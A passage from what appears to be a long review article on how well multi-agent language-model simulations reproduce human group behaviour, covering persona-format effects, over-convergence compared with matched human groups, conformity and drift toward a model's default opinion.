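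Qwen3-32B's agents rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting would have earned them 40. Their threshold was close to people's in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B's agents accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. R1-Distill was the only one of the twelve models with a threshold of 40, and the only one with special training in reasoning.

The average rejection rate hides these differences. A model that rejects every offer gets credit for rejecting the low ones, even though it isn't responding to the payoffs. The test has no human benchmark for the altered game, so it can show that agents ignore an incentive but not whether people would respond the same way. People might not adjust perfectly to the 40 points either.

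These results also complicate the principle of unawareness. Bin Tareaf asked the models separately whether they could name each experiment, and their answers predicted none of the behaviours in the tests, though a moderate relationship would be hard to detect with only twelve small models. A model may recognise an experiment without changing its behaviour, so the 65.2 per cent recognition rate doesn't mean that memory distorted that share of the results. Altering the payoffs is a more direct test because it shows whether the memory affects what the agents do.

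Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. That text shouldn't describe later experiments, but it also wouldn't cover social media or current politics, so researchers couldn't use these models for many simulations.

### A convention that formed too quickly

Bin Tareaf arrived at a wrong explanation using the naming game, which researchers have used to argue that groups of agents can develop their own conventions. The program repeatedly pairs up 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair picks one of ten names, aiming to match its partner. A convention has formed when at least 95 per cent of the last 50 pairs matched.

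In six models, a convention had formed after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the rule can detect one. In the five for which Bin Tareaf had kept the full record, both agents in each of the first 20 pairs chose the first name in the list. Two agents choosing at random would choose the same name one time in ten. This suggested that the agents had retrieved the answer from memory rather than negotiated it.

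But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program had counted any unreadable reply as a vote for the first name. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own random order of names and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models still formed conventions on the same name as before, but now needed 75 to 129 interactions. A sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B, formed one in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

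So the agents did negotiate to some extent, but the shared list had hidden it. The negotiation was quicker than in a standard rule-based version of the game, which typically takes 2,076 interactions, because the agents already favoured the same name. Each model had only a few runs with shuffled names, so the exact times are uncertain.

Bin Tareaf built SILICA to catch misleading design details, but its original tests didn't include this one. The idea for it came from reading the transcripts. A simulation can pass every check on a list even if its result depends on something nobody thought to vary.

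### The same persona in two formats

Ye and colleagues tested more capable models than Bin Tareaf did. In the May 2026 paper on robustness audits, they wrote the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, gives more detailed results. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when their personas were paragraphs and in 23.0 per cent when they were lists. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

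They also had each agent play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating. The switch from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27.1 points on average in these games, so testing the agent only this way would have underestimated the effect on a pair by almost two thirds. Three of the four strategies ignore what the agent does, while a second language model can respond to a betrayal by betraying in turn. The effect was also larger in pairs for Claude and Gemini, but it was 8.8 points smaller for DeepSeek, so interaction doesn't always increase this sensitivity.

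A change of format can alter the group while barely changing the most visible behaviour of individuals. In another simulation, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation write, repost and answer posts. When Ye and colleagues rewrote GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points into prose, the agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but they directed reposts and replies at the same target only 55.1 per cent of the time. Some of this difference in targets would occur between any two runs. But the agents with prose personas also consistently engaged more with agents who disagreed with them, so the network was less divided. A test that checked only how often agents post or reply would not have detected this change.

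Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS for finding such effects systematically. It separates eight kinds of change to the simulated system, such as who can see whom, from five kinds of change to how the prompt presents that system. Researchers should first decide which changes ought to matter for their claim. A result that depends on the network may hold only for certain networks, but researchers shouldn't present a result as a finding about people if it depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points.

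Ye and colleagues call for stronger checks on more ambitious claims, with the strictest checks on policy advice. They acknowledge that testing everything is impractical. A result that passes these checks can still be wrong, because agents may be unrealistic in the same way in every format.

*Multi-Agent LLM Simulation* takes the idea further.

The position paper *Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard* treats a simulation's outcome as a random draw that depends on the environment and the prompts, not a direct measurement. On this view, GPT-5.2 has no single cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and researchers should report how the rate varies with the prompt.

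### Who acts when, and who knows what

Li and Tao argue that the agents' environment can matter more than what the agents say to one another. In their breakdown of a simulation step, the program determines what each agent can see and which agents may act. Those agents choose their actions, their memories and beliefs change, and the program updates the environment. Making the agents more realistic does not change the program's rules, just as more realistic players would not change the rules of the board game in Coleman's comparison.

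Granovetter's crowd of 100, with thresholds from 0 to 99, shows how much the order of turns can matter. Suppose a simulation lasts ten rounds, and in each round the agents decide one after another whether to join the riot, seeing everyone who has joined so far. If they act in order from the lowest threshold to the highest, all 100 join in the first round. If the same people act in the opposite order, only one joins per round, so the simulation ends with 10 rioters.

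Li and Tao also object to the way many simulations introduce news. If the program puts a new regulation into every prompt, all agents learn about it at once, but many real people would hear about it late or never. The simulation then omits much of what determines the regulation's early effects.

Li and Tao report no experiments, but the social media simulation partly supports them. In May, Ye and colleagues started it from networks that differed only modestly in how often agents with similar views were linked. The share of interactions between agents on the same side, weighted by frequency, was 46 per cent in the network where such links were least common and 54 per cent in one where they were slightly more common. Two researchers who chose different starting networks could therefore disagree about whether the simulation produced an echo chamber. But the agents' views were fixed, so the experiment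 can't show whether the network matters more than persuasion.

The evidence on scheduling is less consistent. In May, the agents' activity rate had no significant effect with GPT-5.2, while a longer feed made the network more divided. In October, activity rate had a significant effect in all four models, and feed length had no significant effect with GPT-5.2. One audit of one model is evidently not enough to show which settings can safely be ignored.

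### In defence of simple designs

Researchers can reply that some of these faults are deliberate. An experiment that tells agents only how many friends each person has can isolate the effect of popularity. If the agents also chat, someone may become popular because of their personality, which makes it harder to tell whether popularity or personality mattered. Laboratory experiments with people simplify life in the same way.

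Simple designs also take less computation to repeat. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the list of friend counts with conversations, the number of conversations grew with the square of the number of agents. They had to reduce the network from 2,500 agents to 300, which made it harder to detect a difference between the two designs.

This is a good defence of leaving things out, and Zhou and colleagues accept it for factors that are part of the research question. It doesn't justify telling agents to show confirmation bias and then reporting the bias as a discovery. Simplifying the prompt also doesn't simplify the model. A person in Granovetter's rule has only a threshold, while a language model in an equally simple game still has preferences among names and memories of the experiment. These may influence its choices more when the prompt contains little else.

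Larooij and Törnberg (2026), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, conclude that generative social simulations lack both the simplicity of formal models and the empirical support of models built on data. Changing the payoffs and shuffling the names can reduce this problem, and both are easiest to do in a simple game. The strongest argument for simple designs is therefore that researchers can check them thoroughly, though few have done so.

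### What better designs would not fix

Some failures remain when the design changes. In SILICA's public goods game, ten of the eleven models didn't reproduce the human decline in contributions. None of the format changes Bin Tareaf tried produced the decline in any of these ten, and content changes did so only occasionally. But when Bin Tareaf ran the same game with simple rule-based players that give more when the others give more, their contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent. The game can therefore produce the human pattern, so the more likely cause of the failure is how the language models respond to one another.

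Scheduling can't explain persona collapse either, because the agents in Xiao and colleagues' study answered their questionnaires alone. The design alone also doesn't explain why the same change of format overturned the result in GPT-5.2 but barely changed it in DeepSeek.

When each agent had its own shuffled list of names, the agents still favoured the same name before they could learn from each other. Neither the order of the names nor the program's treatment of unreadable replies could explain this, which suggests a cause within the model. This is an example of a shared prior, a tendency that all agents on one base model have before they interact. Researchers can avoid adding to it with careless prompts, but a group that runs on a single model will still start with it.

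## Whether simulated groups end where matched human groups ended

A shared prior only matters if it makes groups of agents behave differently from groups of people. The most direct test is to give agents the starting views of real participants, let them talk, and compare where the two groups end up. SILICA's public goods game is a less direct test because its agents didn't represent particular people. Most models matched people's first contribution but none matched their last, which suggests that a realistic start isn't enough.

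### Discussions in groups of four

For DEBATE, Chuang and colleagues paid 2,788 Americans to discuss statements such as "Angels are real" in groups of four. Each person first rated the statement privately, from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), and gave a reason. Each person then met a different member of the group in each of three rounds. In every pair, both people wrote a short public post and chatted with each other for four minutes. At the end, everyone rated the statement privately again.

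Because each person met each of the others exactly once, the researchers know what everyone had seen at every point. In the full simulation, the digital twins started from the same ratings and first posts, then generated the rest of the discussion themselves.

They score the result at three levels. For single opinions, they measure how far an agent's position is from that of the person it plays. For changes of opinion, they compare how far the agent and the person moved. For convergence, they look at the group's standard deviation (SD) before and after:

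ΔSD = SD of the final positions − SD of the starting positions

The convergence error is the gap between the agents' ΔSD and the people's, averaged over all groups.

Since each agent starts from its person's own rating, the first two errors are practically the same for private opinions. An agent that ends one point too high has also moved one point too far up. Convergence is different. Suppose four people start at 1, 2, 5 and 6, with an SD of 2.06, and two models simulate their discussion:

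| | Final positions | Average error per person | ΔSD | Convergence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 3, 5, 6 | – | −0.14 | – |
| Model A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | −0.94 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 1, 2, 6, 5 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Models A and B are equally wrong about the individuals, but A's errors are all towards the middle, so the group loses almost half of its spread, while B's errors leave the spread unchanged. Among the seven real models that Chuang and colleagues compared, those that predicted individuals better also tended to predict convergence better, though the relationship was far from perfect.

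For the main results, the researchers used groups that they had kept out of all training. The table gives the average ΔSD:

| | Public posts | Private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning | −0.11 | −0.06 |

People's private opinions converged slightly, while those of the untuned agents converged more than three times as much. The difference in public posts is less certain, because Chuang and colleagues report margins of ±0.17 for the people and ±0.14 for the agents.

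Much of the excess came from agents that started at the ends of the scale. People who started there mostly still felt strongly afterwards, while the agents moved towards the middle. Some agents moved even further. One played a person who distrusted the major news organisations. That person still called them "very biased" in the last round, but the agent announced "a change of heart" and ended at 6, the opposite end of the scale from where it started.

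### Training on human discussions

Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, meaning they trained the existing models further on a narrower set of examples. Each example contained what one participant had seen so far and what that participant wrote next. All three models improved on all three scores, both for new groups and for topics that weren't in the training data. The fine-tuned Llama agent that played the news sceptic stayed at 1.

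Individual changes of opinion still didn't match people's well, even though the average convergence was now close. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, simulated groups whose members share a political party. People in such groups become more accurate after seeing each other's estimates, and so did agents with detailed personas. Here too, fine-tuning on human data made the agents' group behaviour more human-like on questions outside the training data.

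Even after fine-tuning, the agents in DEBATE did worse when they generated the whole discussion than when they only continued a human one. As in imitation learning, early mistakes lead to situations that the training didn't cover. For example, if one agent gives in too soon, its partner meets less opposition than the matching human did.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that untuned agents over-converge because they respond too strongly to their partners. People tended to move towards their first partner's position, and the agents did so more consistently. But this pattern could also appear if the agents ignored their partners. An agent at 6, the top of the scale, can only have a partner at 6 or below, so if it drifts towards the middle, it will usually seem to move towards its partner. Only a solo reference, with agents run without partners, can separate the two explanations.

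### A puzzle with a right answer

Most of DEBATE's topics have no agreed answer, so its scores don't show whether the agents converged on the correct one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) uses the Wason card task, which has a correct solution.

Four cards show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people pick A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

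Shao replayed 100 groups from DeliData, a public collection of text chats in which people solved this puzzle together. Each agent received one participant's answer from before the discussion and was told to defend it. On every turn, the agent was reminded of this and could write a message or pass. Without a starting answer to defend, the agents would have solved the puzzle far more often than people, as current models do. Only 11 per cent of the human participants had the right answer before the discussion, and 33 per cent had it afterwards. The agents all ran on DeepSeek's V4 Flash, either in chat mode or in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before answering.

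How often the people reached full agreement depends heavily on the scoring rule:

| Rule for counting the human groups | Groups | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which every member posted | 45 | 51.1% |

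About a fifth of the participants never posted anything. Suppose three people settle on A and 7, while the only answer on record for a silent fourth is their initial one, A and 4. The first rule counts this group as disagreeing, even if the fourth person has changed their mind or left. The program, by contrast, prompted every agent for a final answer.

The most sensible comparison therefore uses the 45 groups in which everyone had spoken. The people reached full agreement 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 85.2 per cent for agents in chat mode and 95.6 per cent for agents in reasoning mode.

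Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results. The preregistered plan was to compare all 100 groups under the first rule, which gives 24 per cent for people against 86 and 96 per cent for the two modes. The later comparison made the gap about 28 points smaller in both modes, which lessens the usual concern about choosing a comparison afterwards. The comparison based on submitted answers, which Shao also added after seeing the results, gives almost the same gaps, of 34.0 and 43.9 points.

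The 45 groups had 3.2 members on average, compared with 4.4 in the rest, so the gap may be different in larger groups. Restricting the comparison to these groups also leaves out the agents' unrealistic habit of almost always speaking. Only 0.2 per cent of them stayed silent throughout, although they were free to pass.

### What happened when the set-up changed

The program normally ended a discussion once the agents had agreed for two rounds in a row, which could have made a temporary agreement final, so Shao ran one version without early stopping. Shao ran another with a disguised puzzle because the model might have recognised the original, which is famous. In a third version, the agents couldn't see each other's messages. The table gives the percentage of all 100 groups that agreed on the right answer and on a wrong one. Under the first scoring rule, 11 per cent of the human groups agreed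 on the right answer and 13 per cent on a wrong one.

| | Chat: right | Chat: wrong | Reasoning: right | Reasoning: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 54.0 | 32.0 | 84.0 | 12.0 |
| No early stopping | 55.0 | 32.0 | 88.3 | 11.7 |
| Disguised puzzle | 36.7 | 43.3 | 24.7 | 74.0 |
| Messages hidden, no early stopping | 26.3 | 4.7 | 91.0 | 0.0 |

Early stopping clearly wasn't the cause. The disguised puzzle kept the logic but replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed nearly every time, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer, so agreement usually didn't mean that a group had solved the puzzle. Nobody tested people on the disguised puzzle, though, and its rule sounds less natural, so human groups might also have made more mistakes on it.

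The runs with hidden messages suggest agents in the two modes agree for different reasons. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent when the agents couldn't read each other's messages, so most of the agreement depended on the exchange. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent. These agents mostly solved the familiar puzzle by themselves, despite the instruction to defend their assigned answers. Reading each other's messages also made agreement on a wrong answer more common in both modes. Shao didn't hide the messages in the disguised version, so it is unclear whether the 74 per cent came from the conversation or from a mistake the agents would have made alone.

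Prompting helped only partly. In chat mode, telling the agents to defend their assigned answers lowered the rate of full agreement from 98.7 to 81.7 per cent. Reminding them of those answers on every turn brought the rate back up slightly, to 86.0 per cent.

Shao also tried Qwen3-14B, a small model from another developer. Its groups agreed fully in 65.7 per cent of cases, more often on a wrong answer than on the right one. That is far above the 24 per cent for human groups under the strictest rule, but only 9 to 14 points above the two more lenient counts that cover nearly all the groups. How much more often simulated groups agree than human ones evidently depends a lot on the model.

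### Groups that disagree too much

Simulated groups can also converge less than human groups. In a supplementary note, Shao applied the same method to a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring. There were only 20 students, in five groups. Eight had experience of job hunting and twelve didn't, and their average opinions differed at first. The distance between the two averages, measured across five questions, fell from 2.59 to 0.60 by the end. Agents that weren't reminded of their starting opinions closed only about a third as much of the distance as the students did, and agents that were reminded closed about two thirds as much.

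This is weak evidence that agents under-converge on subjective questions. Shao ran each version only once, and used a different, locally run model to keep the students' texts private. The result also doesn't directly contradict DEBATE, where agents over-converged on mostly subjective questions, because the measures differ and two subgroups can have the same average while their members still disagree.

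A much larger comparison provides stronger evidence. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 771 human groups from a study of foreign-policy decisions. Some were groups of equals, while others had a leader who made the final choice after hearing from advisers. All the groups faced three tasks: choosing between a certain and a risky response to an epidemic, such as saving 200 of 600 people for sure or taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone; judging whether a military incident was deliberate; and saying how strongly they supported a proposal whose stated author varied.

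The table gives the average variance of the members' final answers, scored from 0 to 1:

| Task | Equals: people | Equals: agents | With a leader: people | With a leader: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain or risky response | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Deliberate or accidental | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Support for the proposal | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The agents disagreed more than people did on the epidemic task and less on the other two. Transcripts described by Zhu and colleagues may explain this. Agents often chose the certain or the risky response according to their persona's attitude to risk, then stuck with it. When judging the military incident, they focused on the words "without further information" in the instructions and all became cautious.

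Part of the difference comes from the questionnaire. In groups of equals, people who thought their group was unanimous reported the group's decision, not their own view. This hides some human disagreement, so it exaggerates how much more the agents disagreed on the epidemic. Advisers in groups with a leader did report their own views, and in those groups the gap was half as large.

Zhu and colleagues matched the simulated and human groups on size, roles and version of the task, but drew the personas separately from the original survey. An agent could therefore have quite different opinions from the person it replaced, and some of the extra disagreement may have existed before anyone spoke. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and only 879 of 1,619 pairs of groups had answers complete enough to compare.

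The simulated groups did fairly well at reproducing the direction of effects. The original study tested how changes to a task affect decisions, for example whether people take more risks when the epidemic text mentions lives lost instead of lives saved. The effects had the same direction among people and agents in five of six comparisons. Someone who only wants to choose which effects to test on people could use such a simulation, even though it gives the wrong amount of disagreement.

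### Ending on the wrong side

A simulated group can also have a realistic amount of agreement and still end with different opinions from the matched human group. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 agents from the records of people in the panel's first survey. They gave each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, had it read short summaries of both sides, and put the agents into groups of six for three rounds of discussion. They repeated this with six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5.

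Among human panel members who took a side, 57.0 per cent initially favoured resuming construction. Support rose to 59.3 per cent after they studied the arguments and was 59.2 per cent after a three-day meeting. The agents' initial support ranged from 28.7 to 89.0 per cent, depending on the model. After the discussion, it ranged from 30.6 to 49.1 per cent, so all six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction. With Qwen-3.8-flash, support fell from 89.0 to 43.0 per cent.

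All six models gave the panel's real recommendation when Jang and colleagues asked them for it directly, so a lack of that knowledge can't explain their errors. Using a fictional name for the power plant didn't bring any model more than two points closer to the panel.

The agents' final figures were wrong partly because their starting views were wrong. Five facts about a person are a poor guide to their view of nuclear power. When Jang and colleagues told the agents what their real counterparts had first answered, the final figures came closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents stayed on the side they had been given. The panel's figure hardly changed during the meeting, so agents that never reconsidered would have matched it almost perfectly. As in the cooperation study, a correct final figure would therefore have been weak evidence that the agents behaved realistically during the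 meeting.

Jang and colleagues also tested how agents respond to the same argument from different sources. In all six models, fewer agents changed sides when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that agents over-converge because they respond too strongly to their partners, though a single labelled argument is very different from a four-minute chat.

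### Agreement on different things

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 24 members, of whom 0 to 75 per cent were agents and the rest were people. All the members of a group described the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired members at random, then showed each of them their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

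Chen and colleagues measured agreement by how similar in meaning the final descriptions were, on average. The score was 0.695 in the all-human group and about 0.75 when agents made up 12.5 per cent of the members. It fell to 0.534 when a third of the members were agents, but was 0.725 when three quarters were.

The groups with the fewest and the most agents agreed about equally strongly, but on very different descriptions. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" in the groups with the fewest agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in those with the most, where comparisons to real things had nearly disappeared. In round one, the agents' descriptions were already much more alike than the people's, a direct sign of a shared prior. The agents also changed their wording less in the early rounds. With enough agents in the group, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents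 moved towards theirs, even though the people reported being less happy with the result.

A simulation of this game that reproduced only the strength of agreement could have seemed realistic while predicting the wrong convention. The exact pattern across the five groups is less certain, because the study apparently ran only one group for each share of agents. The agents also all came from one model family, Qwen2.5-VL. When Chen and colleagues switched to a smaller version of the model in the group where a third of the members were agents, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725.

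*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* studies a freer kind of interaction, the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which players invent a story together by speaking and acting for their characters. The researchers measured creativity and group cohesion in the text of 985 human games. They then had agents play seven of these games, with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns, for 69 to 502 turns each. The agents' games were more cohesive and less creative than the human ones, and simple persona prompts didn't eliminate the difference. The result is preliminary because only seven games were simulated, and cohesive players don't necessarily agree with each other. But it shows that simulated and human groups also differ outside surveys and puzzles, even when the agents have hundreds of turns in which to diverge.

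### What a decisive comparison would need

None of these studies used agents built from long interviews, which the defenders of simulated groups consider the most realistic. The fine-tuned models in DEBATE are small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Shao's main results come from a single DeepSeek model. Jang and colleagues used several recent models, but mostly without the panel members' real starting opinions.

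The human groups were also mostly small and short-lived. In DEBATE, groups of four strangers talked for less than half an hour. Families, colleagues and neighbours know each other, have to live with the outcome, and may return to an argument for years. The Korean panel met for three days, but its simulated version had only three rounds and no experts to question.

To find out whether the error depends on the task, researchers would have to run the same models on both puzzles and matters of opinion, with the same scoring rule for people and agents. Most studies so far have changed the model, the task and the measure at once. The comparison would also need many groups. With 45 groups, a human agreement rate of 51 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points, so agents that agreed 60 per cent of the time would be hard to tell from people. A margin of 5 points requires nearly 400 groups,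 which is fewer than DEBATE included. Human groups with the same starting opinions also reach different outcomes, so researchers would first need to measure how much those outcomes vary.

Suppose someone ran this experiment with strong models and interview-based agents, fixed the scoring in advance, and used topics not used in training. If the agents ended on the same sides as the people, with as much disagreement and as many shared mistakes, over-convergence would look like a fault of earlier agents. If they still agreed too much on nearly every task, more realistic individual agents would not be enough. If they agreed too much on some tasks and too little on others, as GPT-4o's groups did, no single correction would work, and each new kind of simulation would need its own human groups for comparison.

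## How much diversity agents lose alone and how much in conversation

When a simulated group agrees too much, the conversation is a likely cause. Each reply goes into other agents' prompts, so a point one agent makes in round two can appear in twenty replies by round four. If all the agents run on one base model, an argument that sways one will probably sway the others. The agents may also lean toward agreement because developers train these models to give answers people like, and people tend to like being agreed with.

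*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) supports this suspicion. In its idea-generation experiments, how agents interacted explained 42 per cent of the variation in how diverse their ideas were, while prompt wording explained about 9 per cent. Senior experts produced more varied ideas than junior staff when everyone had equal standing, and variety collapsed only when the experts also had authority over the others. However, the two percentages come from separate analyses, and they compare groups with other groups, not with agents working alone.

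Models also conform to their peers. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people went along with a unanimous wrong group in about 32 per cent of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tests models in a similar setting, where seven peers all give the same wrong answer, and reports that conformity depends on who the peers are. *CONCAT* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that repeating a wrong answer can sway a model, but that larger and more confident models are less easily swayed.

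But an agent that changes its answer after reading other agents' answers might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions separately. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

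Agents changed their answers in 37 per cent of cases when they reconsidered alone, 47 per cent when they saw their peers' answers without the reasoning, and 51 per cent when they also saw the reasoning. The 47 per cent figure therefore overstates conformity. Of the 2,436 changes agents made after seeing answers without the reasoning, 55 per cent came from agents that also changed when they reconsidered alone. Only 39 per cent came from agents that had kept their answer when alone and then switched to one that a peer had given.

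So GPT-4o does conform, but less than the raw figure suggests. The rate at which models changed their answers without peers ranged from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9 per cent of its answers when told to answer again and 17 per cent when told to reconsider.

### Drift towards the model's own opinion

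The rival explanation is that agents drift towards the opinion the base model would give without a persona, whoever they talk to. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). They had agents playing Republicans and Democrats debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and regularly asked them to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. In some debates, a third agent had only the instruction "You are an American", so its ratings approximated the model's default opinion.

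The default agent's views hardly changed, while the partisans moved towards them. The partisans moved the same way when the default agent was absent. Even two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Taubenfeld and colleagues use as a comparison a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England, which found that discussions in like-minded groups increased polarisation.

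The team then changed the model's opinion by training Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a Republican. When they ran the debates again with the original personas, all the agents, including the Democrats, shifted in the Republican direction. This is better evidence than the drift alone, because only the model had changed.

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found something similar on questions with a known answer. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 exchanged short posts about claims such as "global warming is a conspiracy", and their opinions were rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). In one run, all ten started out fully convinced that global warming is a conspiracy, but their average rating at the end was −1.3. No agent had argued against the claim at the start, so the disagreement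 must have come from the model.

The study also included an early form of solo reference, in which agents with the same personas reported their opinion ten times without reading anything from the others. They too tended to move towards the truth, but less strongly when that meant accepting a true claim than when it meant rejecting a false one. When the claim was that global warming is real and all ten agents started at −2, they only reached −1.2. Chuang and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models harder to reject false statements than to endorse true ones.

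Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured how much of the movement each cause was responsible for. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to do this with an equation. In simplified form, an agent's opinion changes in each round by

α × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + β × (model's opinion − own opinion)

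where α is the strength of the partner's influence and β the strength of the drift. If an agent is at +1 and both its partner and the model's opinion are at −1, the two terms pull the same way and nobody can tell them apart. If the partner is at +2 instead, they pull in opposite directions. Brockers and colleagues therefore ran two-agent discussions from every combination of starting opinions, on 12 topics and with six models. Their full equation also includes a tendency to agree with any statement and a tendency to stick to the first opinion voiced, and lets all four effects fade over time.

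Drift alone explained more of the change in opinion than any other single effect in all six models. In the two most capable, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner's influence tended to be at least as strong. But these two changed their opinions least, so conversation may matter more in them mainly because they drift less. The split between drift and influence was estimated from conversations, not from agents working alone, so it depends on the equation being roughly right.

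### The same agents alone and together

Fadel and colleagues used their solo references to measure directly how much diversity agents lose alone and how much they lose in conversation. Their 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration, and whether politics should move left or right. These questions have no correct answer, so agreement can't simply mean that the agents found it. Twelve agents started on each side and one was neutral. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B.

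Combining three models, four topics and three random seeds gave 36 populations. The agents in each population went through ten rounds alone and ten rounds on each of three networks, for a total of 36 solo runs and 108 group runs. In the full network, every agent read all the others. In the "small world" network, agents sat in a ring and mostly read their six nearest neighbours, with a few links to distant agents. The third network had two dense communities with few links between them.

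All four runs of a population used the same texts from round one, so they started with the same variance, and any difference between them must have arisen later. The table shows averages, and its last column gives the agents' distance from neutral, where 1 means that everybody feels strongly. At the start, the variance was 0.573 and the distance from neutral was 0.70.

| | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss of variance | Runs with less variance than solo | Distance from neutral |
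|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.324 | 44% | – | 0.60 |
| Full network | 0.075 | 86% | 34 of 36 | 0.81 |
| Two communities | 0.097 | 82% | 33 of 36 | 0.77 |
| Small world | 0.165 | 70% | 31 of 36 | 0.74 |

Both explanations are partly right. Agents lost a good deal of diversity alone, and in 98 of 108 comparisons they lost more in conversation. On the full network, variance fell by 0.498 in conversation and by 0.249, half as much, when the same agents ran alone. On the small-world network, the loss alone was about 61 per cent of the loss in conversation. Without solo runs, a researcher would have attributed the whole loss to conversation.

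Conversation does not necessarily cause exactly the other half of the loss. Subtracting one loss from the other works only if the two are separate and add up, but an agent that would have drifted to neutral alone may instead follow its neighbours to one side. Hao and colleagues found this kind of overlap, as more than half of the changes that followed exposure to peers also occurred without it.

Almost all of the solo loss occurred between rounds one and two, when the variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315. After that it stayed between 0.31 and 0.33, although it should have kept falling if the model pulled its agents a little closer to its own opinion in every round. The pull may act almost immediately, and Brockers and colleagues also found that most movement came in the first exchange or two. The drop may also reflect a change in the prompt, because the instruction to word the opening statement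 as strongly as the assigned belief was gone from round two on. Fadel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 44 per cent loss may come from removing that instruction.

The choice of network made less difference than whether the agents conversed at all. Only the full and small-world networks differed clearly from each other, and that difference was no longer significant when the team used the stance labels that agents gave themselves. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) also found that the network had little effect, in groups of 12 agents judging how likely a claim is to be true. For false claims, changing the network moved a model's final average estimate by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

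### Why the agreement isn't a compromise

People who settle their differences often meet somewhere in the middle. The DeGroot model, in which everyone repeatedly averages opinions, describes this process exactly:

new opinion of i = Σ wᵢⱼ × opinion of j

The weights wᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1 for each person. Suppose five agents start evenly spread from −1 to +1, and each gives half the weight to its own opinion and half to the group's average, which is 0. Every opinion then halves in each round:

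| Round | Opinions | Variance | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5, +1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.5, −0.25, 0, +0.25, +0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.25, −0.125, 0, +0.125, +0.25 | 0.031 | 0.15 |

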